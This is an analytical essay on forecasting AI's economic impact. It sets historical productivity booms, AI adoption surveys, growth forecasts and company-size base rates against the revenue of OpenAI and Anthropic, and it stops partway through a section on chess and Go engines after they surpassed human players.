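The computer boom looks like a level effect, meaning that it raised productivity permanently but its growth rate only temporarily. Output per hour grew 1.5 percentage points a year faster for nine years, which left it about 14% higher than the old trend would have. Growth then returned to the old rate, but the 14% gain remained. IT still contributed 0.64 points of the 1.56% annual growth after 2004, about as much as before 1995. A technology that keeps improving produces one level effect after another, and it adds steadily to growth as long as new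 gains arrive at the same pace, but from 1995 to 2004 they arrived unusually fast.

### Electrification and the productivity J-curve

Gains from a general-purpose technology can take decades to arrive. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but electric motors supplied about 5% of the power in American factories in 1899 and did not supply more than half until around 1919. At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with one big motor and left the old shafts and belts in place. The larger gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the factory around the flow of work.

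Electrification also produced more than one surge in productivity growth. Syverson (2013), in *Will history repeat itself?*, compared the electrical and computer eras and found that growth in the electrical era slowed at about the same stage as it did in 2004–12, then accelerated again. If the computer era had followed the same timetable, growth should have picked up soon after 2012, but it was still weak in 2019. The comparison shows that a slowdown need not be final, but one earlier case is not enough to predict when the next surge will come.

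Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain part of the delay with what they call the productivity J-curve. A firm that adopts a new technology has to retrain staff and redesign procedures. That work is an investment, but statisticians mostly don't count it as output. For example, a firm's 100 workers might produce 100 units a year. Five of them spend a year redesigning procedures, so output falls to 95 while hours stay the same. The next year the five return to their usual work, the new procedures raise everyone's output by 10%, and the firm produces 110. Measured productivity falls 5% and then rises 16%, although the actual gain from the technology is 10%.

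The timing of the computer boom fits this account. The stock of IT equipment and software grew 16% a year in the late 1990s and only 8% a year from 2000 to 2004, yet productivity in the industries that used them surged in the later period. Fernald cites a calculation that lower spending on this unmeasured reorganisation accounts for 0.50 of the 0.81 percentage-point rise in total factor productivity growth between 1996–2000 and 2000–06. On that view, part of the surge came from earlier investment, and the economists who made the calculation warned that slower growth would follow.

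The J-curve is less useful for forecasting, because it predicts weak productivity figures while firms are still investing in a technology, and a technology of little use would also produce weak figures. Forecasters would need a separate measure of how much firms are spending on reorganisation to tell the two cases apart.

### How far AI has spread

A level effect arrives as firms adopt the technology, so its contribution to growth is roughly

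contribution to growth = gain per adopter × yearly rise in the share of output produced by adopters

If adopters become 10% more productive and their share rises by 7 percentage points in a year, productivity growth is 0.7 points higher that year. If adoption follows an S-shaped curve, this contribution peaks when half have adopted. It falls to zero once everyone has adopted, unless adopters find new gains.

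The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in the last two weeks. Until autumn 2025 it asked about use "in producing goods or services", and since November 2025 it has asked about use "in any of its business functions" (Jeffrey Allen, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, 2026). The share of businesses answering yes to the old question rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to nearly 10% two years later. On the new question, the share was 17.3% in early November 2025, stayed between 17% and 20% from December to May (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026), and reached 24.6% by the start of October 2026 (Census figures in Kent Applied, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*).

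Adoption appears to rise by about 80% in two months if the two series are joined, but most of that jump came from the change in the question's wording. A firm that uses a chatbot for its accounts could truthfully answer no to the old question and yes to the new one. Forecasters cannot correct for this by scaling up the old figures by a single factor, because the new wording raised the reported share by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing.

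Within the new series, the share of firms using AI has grown about 49% a year. At that rate it would pass 100% in the spring of 2030, so growth must slow before then. If adoption instead follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, half of firms will be using AI around the end of 2028. By then the percentage growth rate will have fallen by a third, simply because fewer firms are left to adopt it.

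Some people have already announced a slowdown too early. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of Census data whose title said that AI adoption was trending down among large companies. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) updated the chart with data published in late October 2026. The survey question had changed, and adoption had risen steadily on the new question, reaching 40.7% among firms with 250 or more employees. Because the question changed, the 2025 dip may have been real, but it didn't last.

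How close adoption is to its ceiling depends on what the survey counts. In the Census data for the winter of 2025–26, 18% of firms used AI, but *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that those firms employed 32% of workers. Allen gives figures from two more surveys for November 2025. In a survey of individuals, 41% of the workforce used generative AI at work, though only 12% had used it every day in the previous week. In a survey of executives, 78% of workers were at firms that had adopted AI in some form. The 78% share can grow by less than a third before it reaches 100%, so most future gains at those firms will have to come from heavier or better use.

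### From faster tasks to more output

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. Although 69% of their firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, or about half a percentage point a year.

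Software is where AI has speeded up work most, so it offers a good test of how much of a faster task reaches the final product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They compared each programmer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. For programmers who had adopted every kind of tool, up to agents that work unsupervised, output multiplied as follows:

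| Stage | Output after adoption, as a multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code written | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to steps that people still do, such as reviewing code. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort at 0.25, which is even lower than the 0.4 that Weitzman found between Soviet machines and workers. To see what this implies, give code and review equal weight (an assumption made for simplicity) and set both to 1 at the start:

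output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 comes from 1 − 1/0.25. If code doubles and review stays the same, output rises 21%. If code increases tenfold, output rises 26%, and adding even more code would barely raise it further.

Consumers may be another bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps across four large app marketplaces since mid-2025, but no increase in total use of new apps during their first three months. The study excludes software that companies write for themselves, a large part of the industry, and measures quality only indirectly. The bottleneck may also ease. Autocomplete tools alone raised releases by 10%, and later tools brought the total to 30%. If AI becomes good enough that its code needs little human review, the fixed term in the formula starts to grow.

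### Forecasts of AI's effect on growth

Economists' forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth differ by a factor of several hundred. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects fourteen, published between March 2023 and September 2025. The lowest is Daron Acemoglu's. He assumes that 20% of tasks are exposed to AI and that 23% of those will be profitable to automate within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. He also assumes that automation saves 27% of labour costs on each of these tasks, and that labour is about 57% of total costs. Multiplying 4.6%, 27% and 57% gives a gain of 0.71% over ten years.

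Martin Baily, Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek used much the same method and got a productivity gain 25 times as large. They assume that AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive and that cognitive work is 60% of the economy, which gives a gain of 18% over ten years. Their estimate is larger because it applies AI to more than half of all work instead of a twentieth. Both calculations describe a rise in the level of productivity, not a lasting increase in its growth rate.

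The other forecasts below come from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, the OECD, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, Goldman Sachs, Korinek and Donghyun Suh, and Epoch AI:

| Forecast | Points added to yearly growth | Type of gain |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | One-off, over ten years |
| Penn Wharton | 0.15 | One-off, strongest in 2032 |
| OECD (2024) | 0.25–0.6 | Next decade only |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.7–1.3 | Next decade only |
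| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 | Ten years after wide adoption |
| Baily and colleagues | 2.8 | One-off, plus a lasting extra point |
| Korinek and Suh | growth reaches 18% | Full automation within 20 years |
| Epoch AI | growth reaches 30% by 2035 | Rising automation |

The low forecasts agree partly because they share assumptions. Penn Wharton and an IMF forecast for Europe both use Acemoglu's figure of 23%, which comes from a study of computer vision, not language models. Aghion and Bunel base part of their range on history. They estimate that AI would add 0.8 points a year if it matched the American computer boom and 1.3 if it matched European electrification in the 1920s. The two highest figures depend on machines replacing workers almost everywhere. Output could then be invested in more machines, which would produce more output, without a shortage of workers to slow it down. Cunningham quotes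 Ege Erdil, the lead author of Epoch AI's model, as saying that he doesn't personally expect 30% growth in the United States over the next ten years.

A serious objection to forecasting from the computer boom is that AI's effect on growth might last longer. Computers made certain tasks cheaper, and the gains faded once firms had reorganised around them. AI might also speed up research, so that new technologies would keep arriving faster. Baily and colleagues include this in their most optimistic scenario, which permanently adds one percentage point to annual productivity growth on top of a one-off gain from AI. Productivity then nearly doubles in twenty years, compared with a rise of nearly 60% from the one-off gain alone and about a third without AI.

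But computers also sped up research. Scientists used them to run simulations, search the literature and design new chips. Researchers had better computers in 2004–12 than ever before, yet total factor productivity outside the IT industries grew by only 0.06% a year. People still had to choose the questions, design the experiments and interpret the results, much as they still have to review the code that AI writes. AI could have a more lasting effect than computers did if it takes over those steps as well. If it takes over only some of them, research as a whole will speed up much less than the automated steps do.

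## Revenue growth of large companies, OpenAI and Anthropic

AI has not yet raised measured productivity much, but customers already spend a lot on it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the rival Claude models, had a combined revenue run rate of about $105 billion in August 2026, fifty times as much as at the start of 2024. Thousands of companies have published their sales, so there are many past cases to use in forecasting when the two companies' growth will slow.

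### How fast companies grow at each size

Mauboussin, Callahan and Majd (2016), in *The Base Rate Book*, a report for the bank Credit Suisse, collected the sales of the world's 1,000 most valuable listed companies in each year from 1950 to 2015. They sorted the companies by size and measured how fast each one grew afterwards, with inflation removed. For growth over three years, with starting sales in 2015 dollars, they found:

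| Sales at the start | Median growth, % a year | Standard deviation, points | Share growing over 45% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $325 million | 11.7 | 40.0 | 11.3% |
| $1.25–2 billion | 6.2 | 14.0 | 2.3% |
| $7–12 billion | 3.7 | 10.9 | 0.7% |
| Over $25 billion | 2.2 | 10.9 | 0.3% |
| Over $50 billion | 1.5 | 10.3 | none of 2,152 |

The figures are slightly flattering, because they leave out companies that disappeared during the three years.

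Mauboussin and colleagues apply their tables to Tesla. In February 2015, when Tesla's annual sales were about $6 billion, Elon Musk hoped they would grow 50% a year for a decade. Of 3,898 ten-year records that began at a similar size, none had growth above 35% a year. Musk's plan implied sales of about $350 billion in 2025, and Tesla fell far short, as the tables suggested, with about $95 billion. But that was still growth of about 28% a year after inflation, which fewer than one company in a hundred had managed from that size. A forecast of the median growth rate, 3.7% a year, would have been much less accurate than a forecast of half Musk's rate.

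A company's growth tends to slow as it gets bigger, for several reasons. A company with 5% of its market can grow tenfold by taking customers from rivals, but one with 50% can at most double that way, and after that it grows only as fast as the market. It can enter new markets, but few are large enough to matter to a company that sells $50 billion a year. The economist Edith Penrose argued in 1959 that management also limits growth, because experienced managers have to train the new ones. A large company also tends to sell many products, whose good and bad years partly cancel out, so very fast growth and very steep declines become rarer.

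Some of these limits are weaker for AI companies. Almost all of Anthropic's revenue comes from one family of models, so slower growth in other products does little to offset the models' growth. It also needs fewer new managers than a retailer growing at the same speed. Its revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

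Fast sales growth persists a little. Mauboussin and colleagues find a correlation of 0.30 between one year's growth and the next year's, and less than 0.2 between consecutive three-year or five-year periods, so companies regress towards the average at least as quickly as countries do. Among American companies in the second half of the twentieth century, 6.3% of those that survived for five years had above-median growth in sales per share in each of those years, compared with the 3.1% expected by chance. But long runs of fast profit growth were no more common than expected by chance, probably because high profits attract competitors.

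### Choosing a class by similarity

Fixed size classes can separate similar companies. A company with sales of $11.9 billion has more in common with one at $12.1 billion than with one at $7.1 billion, yet the tables put the first two in different classes. Theising, Wied and Ziggel (2021), in *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth*, also object that nobody had tested whether such classes forecast well. They instead build a separate class for each company from the past companies closest to it on a measurable property chosen by the forecaster, such as profit margin. The forecast is the distribution of those companies' growth in later years.

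A range like this is harder to score than a single number, so Theising and colleagues check where in the range each actual outcome fell. If the ranges are accurate, a tenth of outcomes should fall in the lowest tenth, half should fall below the middle, and so on. In tests on 21,808 American companies from 1950 to 2019, they found that past profit margins were among the best properties to match on. *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (Theising, 2024) matches on several properties at once, including past sales growth. Compressing many properties into a few combined ones improved the scores by 38% to 71%, depending on how far ahead the forecast was.

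The method still requires a tradeoff between the size of the reference class and its similarity to the company being forecast. Theising sets a minimum of 20 members, which is a problem for a company with no close matches. If a forecaster asks for the 20 companies most similar to one that triples billions of dollars of sales in a year, the algorithm will return 20 companies even if the closest match grew half as fast.

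### The forecast for OpenAI

In autumn 2025 OpenAI expected revenue of $13 billion for the year. It planned to multiply that by 2.3 in 2026, by 2 in 2027 and by 1.6 in 2028, reaching nearly $100 billion. In *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* (Epoch AI, October 2025), Greg Burnham found seven American companies in the past fifty years whose annual revenue had grown from about $10 billion to $100 billion in a decade or less. Tesla and Meta took seven years, Nvidia, Apple and Amazon eight, Walmart nine and Google ten. Their median growth was 1.3× a year, while OpenAI's plan required almost 2×. Judging by these precedents, Burnham thought OpenAI would "probably not" meet its projection.

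Growth as fast as OpenAI planned is also rare in the size tables. OpenAI's revenue of $13 billion is a little under $10 billion in 2015 dollars, and only 42 of the 5,984 three-year records in that size class had growth above 45% a year. OpenAI was planning for about twice that rate.

Burnham says he had no complete database of company revenue, so he found his cases by asking three AI systems. He checked some of the answers by hand and asked readers to send him faster examples. He left out growth through mergers, and he concentrated on recent American companies so that they would have similar access to markets and capital. All seven of his companies reached $100 billion, so their typical growth of 1.3× a year can't be used to estimate a company's chance of getting there.

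Two companies fit the pattern badly. Nvidia took eight years, but almost all of its growth came in two of them, when its revenue slightly more than doubled each year, starting from about $28 billion. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, took only five years. Burnham found only two other companies that more than doubled their revenue in a year when starting from above $10 billion. They were Gilead, which had a new hepatitis C drug, and Cheniere Energy, which benefited from a spike in gas prices. Revenue at both soon levelled off and fell.

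Companies have also been reaching $100 billion in annual revenue faster. Microsoft took 28 years to grow from $1 billion to $100 billion, Amazon took 18, Google 14 and ByteDance 6, according to FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and Profitability in 2026* (2025). Inflation and economic growth explain part of this trend, since $100 billion was about 1.7% of US GDP in 1990 and about 0.3% in 2025.

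The best argument that OpenAI could reach $100 billion in revenue in 2028 was its current growth rate. Epoch AI's *OpenAI’s revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025) compared a single steady growth rate with a model that allowed one change of rate, and found that the change improved the fit enough to justify the extra complexity. Revenue had grown at 13.8× a year for most of 2023 and at 3.2× a year from then until August 2025. OpenAI had already slowed sharply once, then, and had since grown at a steady rate for more than a year and a half. At 3× a year, it could slow a good deal and still reach $100 billion in 2028.

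How much weight should current speed get? The correction for regression to the mean gives one answer. With median one-year growth of 5.8% and a correlation of 0.30, a company that has just tripled its sales, which is growth of 200%, should grow next year by

5.8 + 0.30 × (200 − 5.8) = 64%

Very few companies in the data had tripled their sales, so this applies the formula well beyond the cases it came from. FutureSearch, which looked at OpenAI's products one by one, was more optimistic. In May 2025 it forecast a run rate of $39 billion by mid-2027, or growth of about 2× a year, with an 80% chance that the run rate would be between $11 billion and $70 billion.

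### What happened next

Both forecasts for OpenAI were too low. Its revenue run rate tripled again, from $13 billion in August 2025 to more than $40 billion a year later, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), also published by Epoch AI. The run rate passed FutureSearch's central figure almost a year early, though it was well within the forecast's range. Revenue for 2026 should come to about $35 billion, compared with the $30 billion in OpenAI's plan. It is not yet clear whether revenue will reach $100 billion in 2028.

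You and Bye add OpenAI and Anthropic together. In billions of dollars of run rate:

| Period | Start | End | Added | Added, as % of start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.1 | 6.5 | 4.4 | 210 |
| 2025 | 6.5 | 30 | 23.5 | 362 |
| January to August 2026 | 30 | 105 | 75 | 250 |

The figures show no sign of a base effect, which would make each year's added revenue smaller relative to the total. Revenue tripled in 2024, and the amount added the next year was more than five times the amount added in 2024. The 250% growth in the last row took less than eight months, a pace that would multiply revenue by 7.5 over a full year.

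Anthropic accounts for most of the acceleration. Its revenue was about $4.6 billion in 2025, judging from its published growth rates, and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Even if its run rate stayed at October's level through December, its 2026 revenue would be more than eleven times its 2025 revenue. Anthropic is therefore the company most likely to beat the seven on Burnham's list, though his article was not about Anthropic.

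Anthropic was also catching up with a larger rival, which is why You and Bye prefer the combined figure. Anthropic's run rate grew from $9 billion at the start of 2026 to $65 billion by August, while OpenAI's grew from about $21 billion to just over $40 billion. Some of Anthropic's new customers would presumably have gone to OpenAI otherwise. But most of the added revenue must have been new to both companies, because Anthropic added $56 billion, more than twice OpenAI's entire run rate in January, and OpenAI's run rate nearly doubled as well.

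OpenAI and Anthropic count sales through cloud platforms differently. Anthropic records the full price as revenue, while OpenAI records only its share. If a customer pays $100 and the platform keeps $20, the sale counts as $100 for Anthropic and $80 for OpenAI. Because Anthropic's part of the two companies' total revenue has grown, this difference makes their combined growth rate somewhat too high.

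Run rates have further weaknesses. Anthropic multiplies usage fees for the last 28 days by 13 and adds a month of subscription fees multiplied by 12, so one strong month raises the figure a lot (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*). Nobody outside the company has verified the figure (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*). Anthropic also estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service. According to Mint, these customers probably include other AI companies training their own models on Claude's answers.

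### Signs of slowing in 2026

In August, You and Bye already saw a hint of slower growth. The combined run rate rose from $30 billion to about $55 billion in the first quarter, then took around four months to nearly double again. Monthly growth therefore fell from about 22% to about 18%, although they warn that the dates and amounts are too rough to take literally. The amount added to the run rate each month still rose, from about $8 billion to $12 billion, but no longer in proportion to the total. This would be the first base effect in the series, though a mild one.

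The evidence became clearer when Anthropic had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public. Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) gives its revenue as $4.73 billion in the first quarter and about $11.6 billion in the second. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, gives third-quarter revenue as $17 billion. Quarter-on-quarter growth was 132%, 144% and then 47%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Updates IPO Filing As Investors Push For Lower Valuation*. In dollars, quarterly revenue rose by $2.7 billion, $6.8 billion and $5.4 billion. The larger base therefore doesn't fully explain the third-quarter slowdown, because the dollar increase also shrank.

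Quarterly revenue is an average over three months, so it reacts late. The run rates date the slowdown better:

| Date | Anthropic's run rate, $ billion | Growth per month since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 9 | |
| Around the end of March 2026 | just over 30 | 49% |
| End of July | 65 | 21% |
| 30 September | 71 | 4.5% |
| 31 October | 81 | 14% |

The first two figures come from a company statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's run-rate revenue skyrockets past USD 30 billion mark*. Reuters got the July figure from an unnamed source, and the September figure is Ehsan's own calculation. If these figures are right, growth nearly stopped in August and September, then picked up in October. Summer holidays may explain part of the slowdown, since Anthropic warns that holidays affect usage.

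Several observers misjudged the dip or the recovery. In October investors had cut their year-end forecasts for Anthropic to about $74 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*. That figure probably refers to the run rate, and if so, Anthropic had passed it by the end of the month. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter, and October's run rate partly supports him. If the run rate kept rising 14% a month, fourth-quarter revenue would be about $23 billion. Anthropic would then add more revenue than it did in the third quarter, but quarterly growth would still fall from 47% to 37%.

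Anthropic warns in its filing that growth in its run rate will slow, possibly sharply. Companies that sell shares routinely list such risks, so the warning is weak evidence. Anthropic's revenue target for 2028 is more informative. PYMNTS reports that the target is $190 billion to $200 billion, which Anthropic would reach by slightly less than doubling its revenue in each of the next two years.

The latest reports of OpenAI's revenue conflict. PYMNTS puts its run rate near $50 billion in October, whereas Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in late September that its annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. Adding Anthropic's $81 billion gives a combined total of about $131 billion or about $151 billion, up from $105 billion in August. The lower total implies growth of about 2.4× a year, slower than in 2024, and the higher one implies about 4.3× a year, almost as fast as in 2025.

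### A burst from coding agents, or something new

You and Bye offer two interpretations of the growth in 2026. The first is that it may be a temporary burst. Around the end of 2025, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5, AI agents became good enough at programming that companies began to pay for them on a large scale. Something similar happened after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, when OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in a year before growth settled at 3× a year. The second is that AI is on its way to automating work throughout the economy, and the companies selling it won't slow down as earlier technology companies did.

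FutureSearch's miss supports the idea that coding agents made the difference. Its central forecast was based on the assumption that nobody would be selling AI software engineers by mid-2027, and that sales of agents to replace other kinds of workers would barely have begun. The weak months of August and September are also consistent with a fading burst. But growth can remain above that of an ordinary large company after a burst ends. After the ChatGPT burst, OpenAI's growth fell to 3.2× a year, still far above the 1.3× of Burnham's winners.

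You and Bye think the answer depends partly on whether revenue comes from progress, meaning better models, or from diffusion, meaning more people using existing models. Diffusion slows after a few years, which is consistent with the adoption surveys. Progress can keep revenue growing if each improvement opens a new market, which then fills up. They expect revenue to keep rising for a while even if progress stopped tomorrow. They argue that if revenue passes $300 billion a year by August 2027, AI will eventually be a trillion-dollar industry whether or not the models improve after that.

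But steady progress produces steady percentage growth only if each new market is larger than the last. Suppose that markets worth $10 billion, $30 billion and $90 billion a year open in successive years and that each fills within a year. Annual revenue goes from $10 billion to $40 billion to $130 billion. If the next two markets are also worth $90 billion each, growth drops to 69% and then 41%, even though the models are improving as fast as before. Programming may have been an unusually good market, since software companies adopt new tools quickly and can test the results. It is hard to predict whether the next kind of work will be worth more.

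Revenue also pays for the computing power that makes models better, and You and Bye describe this as a feedback loop. Such a loop lets additions to revenue keep pace with the total, but it can also work in reverse. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. About $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue. Some contracts require payment even for capacity it doesn't use. If growth stalled, Anthropic would have to cut other spending or borrow, and training of new models could suffer.

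### The six-year limit

However the next year turns out, growth of 3× a year cannot last long. The time until revenue equals the output of the whole world is

years = ln(world output ÷ revenue) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

World output was $118 trillion in 2025, according to World Bank figures cited by Mint. If OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew 3× a year from $105 billion, it would reach that level in 6.4 years. At 2× a year it would take about ten years, and at the 1.3× of Burnham's winners about 27. You and Bye put the time at about six years and call the calculation very naive. They don't expect this to happen, but argue that either growth will slow within six years or AI will have transformed the economy.

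The total sales of all companies are well above economic output, because output leaves out what companies spend on each other's products. This hardly affects the date when revenue would reach the ceiling. If revenue triples every year, doubling the ceiling delays that date by less than eight months.

Some critics reply that such calculations prove nothing about AI, because any company that grows faster than the economy for long enough will end up larger than it. A restaurant chain with sales of $4 billion that grew 15% a year would pass today's world output in about 74 years, and nobody takes that as a sign that restaurants will transform the economy. The critics are right that the limit doesn't show which of the two outcomes to expect. To choose between them, a forecaster needs a reason why customers would keep spending more. But a limit six years away, unlike one 74 years away, is close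 enough to rule out some forecasts that people actually make.

The limit on AI revenue is probably lower than that. Burnham estimated in 2025 that work people can do remotely makes up about 20% of the world economy, or $22 trillion a year. If AI made that work 10% more productive and AI companies kept a tenth of the gain, their revenue would be $220 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue is already between 60% and 70% of that. If AI doubled the productivity of all remote work, the same calculation would give $2.2 trillion, and the two companies would reach it in less than three years if their revenue tripled each year. To keep tripling after that, they would need AI that also does a great deal of physical work, or customers who pay them much more than a tenth of the gain.

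## Chess and Go programs before and after they passed human players

AI companies can keep opening new markets only while their models keep improving. One argument that this improvement will slow resembles the argument that countries grow more slowly once they catch up with richer ones. Language models learn mostly from what people have written, so human knowledge is the frontier they are catching up with. Copying a proof or a programming trick from a text is much easier than discovering it, so progress is fast while there is plenty left to copy. Once a model has absorbed the written record, it has to find new knowledge by experiment and argument, as people do. On this view, progress after that point will be much slower, though AI need not stop at human level, because a model that combines everything in print could outdo any single expert.

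Public human-written text is also finite. In 2024 Epoch AI projected that companies would use it up sometime between 2026 and 2032 (Fortune, 2024).

Board games can test the argument, because we know how well the best people play and programs passed them years ago.

### Chess ratings since 1984

The longest record of chess programs, or engines, comes from the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), which plays them against each other. It uses Elo ratings, the standard chess scale. The highest rating on its list rose as follows:

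| Year | Top rating | Points gained per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 1631 | |
| 1990 | 2138 | 85 |
| 1995 | 2306 | 34 |
| 2000 | 2607 | 60 |
| 2006 | 2902 | 49 |
| 2008 | 3238 | 168 |
| 2019 | 3529 | 26 |
| 2023 | 3586 | 14 |

The last figure comes from Sandin (2023), in *SSDF Rating List 2023-12-31*.

IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but six games are too few to show which player was stronger. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that engines passed the best human players in 2006, when Rybka reached a rating of 2902 and the highest human rating was Kasparov's 2851. That date depends on how the SSDF, which rated the engines, matched its scale to human ratings. It lowered all its ratings several times, including by 100 points in 2000, because the top engines looked too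 strong compared with people (Chess Programming Wiki's *SSDF*). Without the 2000 cut, the estimated date would be a few years earlier.

The top-rated chess engine gained about 58 points a year before 2006 and 40 a year from then until 2023. The catch-up formula predicts a much bigger drop, because engines should have slowed to the pace of human improvement once they caught up. The human record rose only from 2851 in 1999 to Magnus Carlsen's 2882 in 2014, or about 2 points a year. Engines improved roughly twenty times as fast as that for 17 years after passing human players.

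The table shows slower gains after 2008, but two other rating lists do not. rebel13.nl's *ELO progression measured by year* tracks the rating of the best engine running on a single processor. On the CCRL list, that rating rose 35 points a year from 2006 to 2013 and 42 a year from 2013 to 2021. On the CEGT list, it rose 40 and then 62 points a year over the same periods. The total gain was 585 points on CCRL and 778 on CEGT because the lists calculate ratings differently. One grandmaster suspects that CCRL's method counts draws twice.

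### How draws shrink the gains

A rating gap comes from the score, in which a draw counts as half a win:

gap = 400 × log₁₀(score ÷ (1 − score))

Suppose that a new engine wins three games against the old one for every game it loses. The gap it earns depends on how many other games end in a draw:

| Share of draws | New engine's score | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 191 |
| 40% | 65% | 108 |
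| 73% | 57% | 47 |
| 90% | 52.5% | 17 |

An engine that never lost would still be rated only 35 points above its opponents if 90% of its games were draws. Strong engines draw most of their games. In *STC Rating List November 20, 2025* (2025), 64.5% of 243,600 games were draws. Most experts think perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. If they are right, ratings from ordinary games will flatten as engines approach perfect play, at a ceiling set by the game and well above human level.

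Testers can avoid many draws by starting from positions that favour one side and having each engine play both sides. The developers of Stockfish, a leading free engine, measured a gain of up to 50 points for version 16 over version 15. Sandin's list shows a gain of 9 points for the same step, with a margin of error of about 50. The developers measured further gains of up to 46 points for version 17, 46 for version 18 and 44 for version 19, which was released in September 2026. But SCCT (2026), a hobby tester who started from balanced openings, found version 18 only 3 points ahead of version 17, with 73% of games drawn.

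Thinking time is a better measure of progress at this level because draws don't shrink the measured gains. Stockfish's developers say version 17 analyses positions at least six times as fast as version 14 at about the same quality. The two versions came out a little over three years apart, so the time needed fell by more than 40% a year. By that measure, engines were still improving quickly 18 years after they passed the best human players.

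### Hardware and software

Faster computers account for part of the gain. *Measuring hardware overhang*, a 2020 forum post, describes tests of Stockfish 8, a 2016 engine, with less and less computing power. The engine still played at Kasparov's level with the power of a 1994 desktop PC, whereas Deep Blue had used 480 specialised chess chips. The post estimates that better software was worth a 100-fold to 1,000-fold increase in computing power.

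A follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, gives Stockfish 8 a rating of about 3,000 with the computing power of a 1997 PC and 3,400 on modern hardware. The best PC engine of 1997 was rated about 2,420 on the SSDF list. Software therefore accounts for about 60% of the gain from 2,420 to 3,400, and hardware for about 40%. This split is rough because the ratings come from different scales and modern engines are written for modern machines.

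The jump of about 300 points in 2008 happened because the SSDF moved to a faster computer just as a much stronger version of Rybka appeared. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* quotes an estimate that the average engine on the list gained 120 points at the time, which is roughly what the new hardware contributed.

Most of these engines got their strength from searching through millions of positions, not from imitating people. Programmers did write the rules for judging a position, and took many of them from human chess books, but replacing those rules made the engines stronger. Stockfish gained about 130 Elo points in 2020 when it added a neural network (Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*), and in 2024 Stockfish 16.1 dropped the hand-written rules entirely. Chess therefore shows that human level is not itself a barrier, but it is a weak test of an argument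 about programs that learn by imitation.

### Go with and without human games

Go is a better test because DeepMind built programs both with and without human examples. The first, AlphaGo, learned to predict the next move in about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, then improved by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one.

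AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in a 2017 paper, was given only the rules and began by playing random moves. After 36 hours of training it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee, which had trained for several months. After three days it beat that version 100–0. A larger network trained for 40 days reached a rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the version that beat Lee.

The comparison of training times exaggerates the harm of training on human games, since AlphaGo Zero also had a better network and learning method. AlphaGo Master, which used nearly the same method but started from human games, reached an Elo rating of 4,858 and lost to AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11. DeepMind also trained a network of AlphaGo Zero's design only to predict human moves. That network played better at first but then levelled off, and the self-taught program overtook it within 24 hours,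 despite remaining worse at predicting professionals' moves.

Self-play works because the rules of Go give every finished game an exact score with almost no computation. For each position, AlphaGo Zero's network estimated which moves were promising and who was likely to win. A search then tried out sequences of those moves, which usually produced a better choice than the network's initial estimate. After each game, DeepMind's training program adjusted the network towards the moves the search had chosen and towards the actual result. The improved network made the next search better, and the cycle repeated. Because the program played against itself, its opponent was always exactly as strong as it was, so it never ran out of useful games. It played 4.9 million of them in the first three days.

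The same method worked in chess. AlphaZero, a more general version, mastered the game in four hours of training, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. But a program could also keep improving without learning from scratch. Two years after AlphaZero beat Stockfish, Stockfish 11, which had no neural network, was 150 points stronger than the version that had lost.

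### Work with and without checkable answers

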